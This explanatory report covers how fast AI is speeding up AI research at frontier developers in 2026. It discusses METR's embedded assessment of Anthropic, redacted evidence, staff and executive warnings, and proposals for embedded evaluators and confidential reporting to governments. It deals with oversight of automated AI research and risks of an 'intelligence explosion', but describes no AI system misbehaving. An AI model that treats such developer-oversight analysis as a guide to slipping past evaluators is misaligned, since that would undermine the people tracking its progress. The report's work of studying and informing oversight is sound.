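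In the public version of its next report, from August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using one indicator from the private version.

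The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what Anthropic calls its early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, nearly three months after Anthropic's report.

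METR could make these comparisons because Anthropic had given it internal access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October without payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

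Anthropic's threshold counts only the speed-up that comes from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 2.4 at the top of METR's interval, so the estimate isn't precise enough to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

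| Speed compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR's estimates with other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate with models from all developers |
| About 12 times | Anthropic staff's guesses about their own productivity with its best internal model |

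Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The results from the unreleased models made that much harder to believe. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can see this hazard before outsiders do.

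This evidence isn't conclusive, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate real improvement. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The lower figure for all developers could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR gave little weight to the staff's guesses, since an employee can write code 12 times as fast without the company making progress 12 times as fast.

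### Evidence that is also a trade secret

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material.

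Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons: the material was commercially sensitive, and explaining what drove the speed-up could help other developers go faster and make the danger worse.

This problem is more serious here than it was for hacking. Anthropic could show that Mythos found real flaws without revealing how it had trained the model. To show that AI is speeding up research and that nothing will soon stop it, a company may have to disclose which methods are working and how much computing power they need. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion.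 Anthropic removed the analysis, so outsiders can't judge it.

Even so, METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the researcher Paul Christiano to revise their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that they should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing. But the companies had a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably welcome news that its progress had doubled. METR had no such interest, and it had seen data on models that the forecasters had not seen.

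### Who warned whom

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They wrote that leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

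The statement contained no new measurements. Its main evidence was its signatories, many of whom could see their companies' private results. They included senior management, such as Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, unlike the group of OpenAI employees who asked for a right to warn in 2024. Having senior management sign made signing safer for junior staff, but made the statement less of an independent check on the companies. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the controls voluntarily before the government stepped in.

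Pachocki published his own warning alongside OpenAI's figures in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and President Trump, the person best placed to act on it in the United States, disagreed with it.

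On 28 September Pachocki and Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, in a paper addressed to governments. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. They and Hinton warned that years of progress could take months or less. Fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. They acknowledged that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation might prevent such a speed-up.

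The paper relied on figures that companies had already published, including Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's claim about tasks that take days. An academic could have cited the same evidence. The company scientists probably made the argument more credible, but they disclosed nothing in the paper that governments couldn't already read. The paper's proposals were more useful than its evidence. They included emergency plans, limits on how fast capabilities may increase, and the power to stop dangerous experiments.

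### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun embedding evaluators with access similar to an employee's. That access should let them follow a model's progress during training, without waiting for the next risk report.

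METR's assessment, which McCandlish described as separate from this commitment, is a useful guide to what embedded evaluators might achieve. METR saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staffing, and spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own analyses. The company refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. This access let METR correct the impression the August report had given, which no outsider could have done from public data.

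Deciding whom an evaluator may tell is harder. METR could publish its conclusions but not most of its evidence, so the public has to trust its judgement. If embedded evaluators work under similar terms, they could warn the public that research had become three times as fast, but might not be able to explain why they thought so. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agreed that legislators should read the full report. Legislators would not need a subpoena if evaluators could give officials the complete evidence in confidence.

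### Telling governments directly

In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. This would include risks from models that a company uses only internally, which governments then had no way to track. Governments could also test those models continuously and interview technical staff, and might need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

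A confidential report to a government would avoid much of McCandlish's objection to publishing the evidence, since officials don't build competing models. But the developer would still decide what counted as a potentially catastrophic risk. That matters because others may disagree, as when Anthropic judged in its August report that it was below its threshold and METR thought it might be above. Embedded evaluators could check the developer's judgement, and a duty to disclose would get the result to people who can act on it. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use partly serve this purpose. But if research is going twice as fast, the three months between summaries now contain as much progress as six months did before.

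It is also hard to say when a developer should send the report. Clymer and colleagues wanted the duty in place by the time AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities (for example, within a year) with little human help and limited computing power. METR's finding that the July models posed a low risk suggests Anthropic had not reached that point.

They set an earlier threshold for better oversight inside companies, which a developer reaches when it would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. On METR's central figures, giving up AI would cut Anthropic's pace by about 38%, from 1.9 to 1.2 times the old rate. Losing half the staff could slow it by more or less than that, since computing power also limits research. Anthropic may therefore be close to this threshold or already past it, in which case nobody can say exactly when it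 crossed.

Regular measurements suit such a gradual change better than a single warning. The September paper proposed that companies report the share of research they had automated, their rate of progress, how they divided their research spending, and where they used AI in high-stakes research decisions. OpenAI also said the law should require companies to track this kind of progress publicly.

OpenAI's figures show why officials would need several measures at once. In the week after it restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power it gave to experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. But researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. An official who heard only that OpenAI had restricted its most capable model could easily have thought the company's research had slowed far more than it had.
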